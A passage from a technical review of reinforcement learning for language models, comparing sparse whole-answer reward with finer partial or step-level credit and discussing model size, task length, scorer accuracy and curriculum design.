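- *ACE-SQL* (2026) started with a fine-tuned model that selects columns from a database. Rewarding only the exact set improved selection by 2.7 points, while partial credit improved it by 0.8 and made the complete system 1.5 points worse than before training. The paper suspects that partial credit favoured plausible but incomplete selections.

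These results would fit a simple rule that finer feedback helps weak policies but helps strong ones less, or even harms them. ProCredit's advantage from turn-level credit also shrank as the models got larger. But none of these studies separates the effect of the policy's skill from the effects of model size, task length and scorer quality.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

A larger model may benefit less from fine credit, even at the same success rate, because pretraining may already have taught it which steps tend to matter. It could then learn more from a noisy final score. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses sparse reward to train a model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which then teaches a 1.7-billion-parameter model token by token. The small model is trained directly on sparse reward only after this, which raises its accuracy on math problems from 75.4 to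 78.5 per cent when the teacher has 8 billion parameters. The large model's advantage in learning from sparse reward could come from its higher success rate, its size or both.

Harder tasks are often longer too. Suppose a policy gets each choice right 90 per cent of the time. If a task has 40 choices instead of ten, the chance of a perfect attempt falls from 35 to 1.5 per cent. Marking each choice separately then gives about 170 times as much information as a yes-or-no score for the whole attempt, compared with five times for ten choices. Fine feedback therefore looks more useful where the success rate is low, even though the policy is equally good at each choice. The hard network task has both more paths and longer ones than the easy task.

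An imperfect scorer can produce the pattern by itself. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of wrong steps and 10 per cent of right ones. When half of the policy's steps are wrong, 90 per cent of the flagged steps are wrong. When only one step in 100 is wrong, that share falls to about 8 per cent, so almost all the penalties fall on right steps. Fine credit then becomes less useful as the policy improves, but a more accurate scorer might restore its advantage.

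In a better test, researchers would save checkpoints at several success rates during a single training run, then continue training from each one with coarse and fine credit separately. They would use the same tasks throughout and a scorer whose accuracy they had measured at every stage. The experiments with schedules are similar, but they choose a few switch times and don't compare both kinds of credit at each one.

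### Choosing easier tasks instead

A developer can also raise the success rate by changing the tasks instead of the reward. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard network problems with an equal number of easier ones, which had five paths of five points. The model then learned to solve the hard problems with only whole-answer credit for correct paths. A model trained only on the easier problems solved about 65 per cent of the hard ones.

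The easier tasks have to teach a skill that the hard task needs. When the easier tasks had two paths of five points, the model often searched only two paths before answering, which isn't enough when there are ten. When they had five paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer without following a path. Neither mixture helped with the hard problems, but combining all the versions did, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier tasks will help.

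Sun and colleagues found the same with their puzzles. Training on one related family led to near-complete success on the target family, while training on another of similar difficulty didn't. Like the target, the successful family required the program to recognise patterns in the tape, whereas the other treated the colours as binary numbers. Here, a suitable curriculum and a warm-up with partial credit both worked. Prakash and Buvanesh's comparison is less direct, because they didn't test partial credit for getting part of a path right.

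Another option is to concentrate on hard tasks and make more attempts at each. *DRIVE* (2025) trains a coding model in two stages. The first makes its solutions more varied, and the second improves it on difficult problems, with 80 attempts per problem. On 33 competition problems, the model's success rate was 11.5 per cent before reinforcement learning, 11.2 per cent after the first stage and 18.2 per cent after the second.

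Changing the tasks keeps the true reward, so it avoids the bias of a partial score. But it requires related tasks or a way to start an attempt partway through. *Reverse curricula* start attempts near the end of a known solution and gradually move the start back. In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task, a learner that guesses could begin after nine right choices, where it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the tenth choice, it could move on to the last two, so it never faces the one-in-1,024 success rate of guessing all ten.

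*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove the credit assignment problem for language agents. When an agent starts near the goal, the final score covers only a few actions. As the start moves back, the score covers more actions, so the agent can still need finer credit after the curriculum has produced its first successes.
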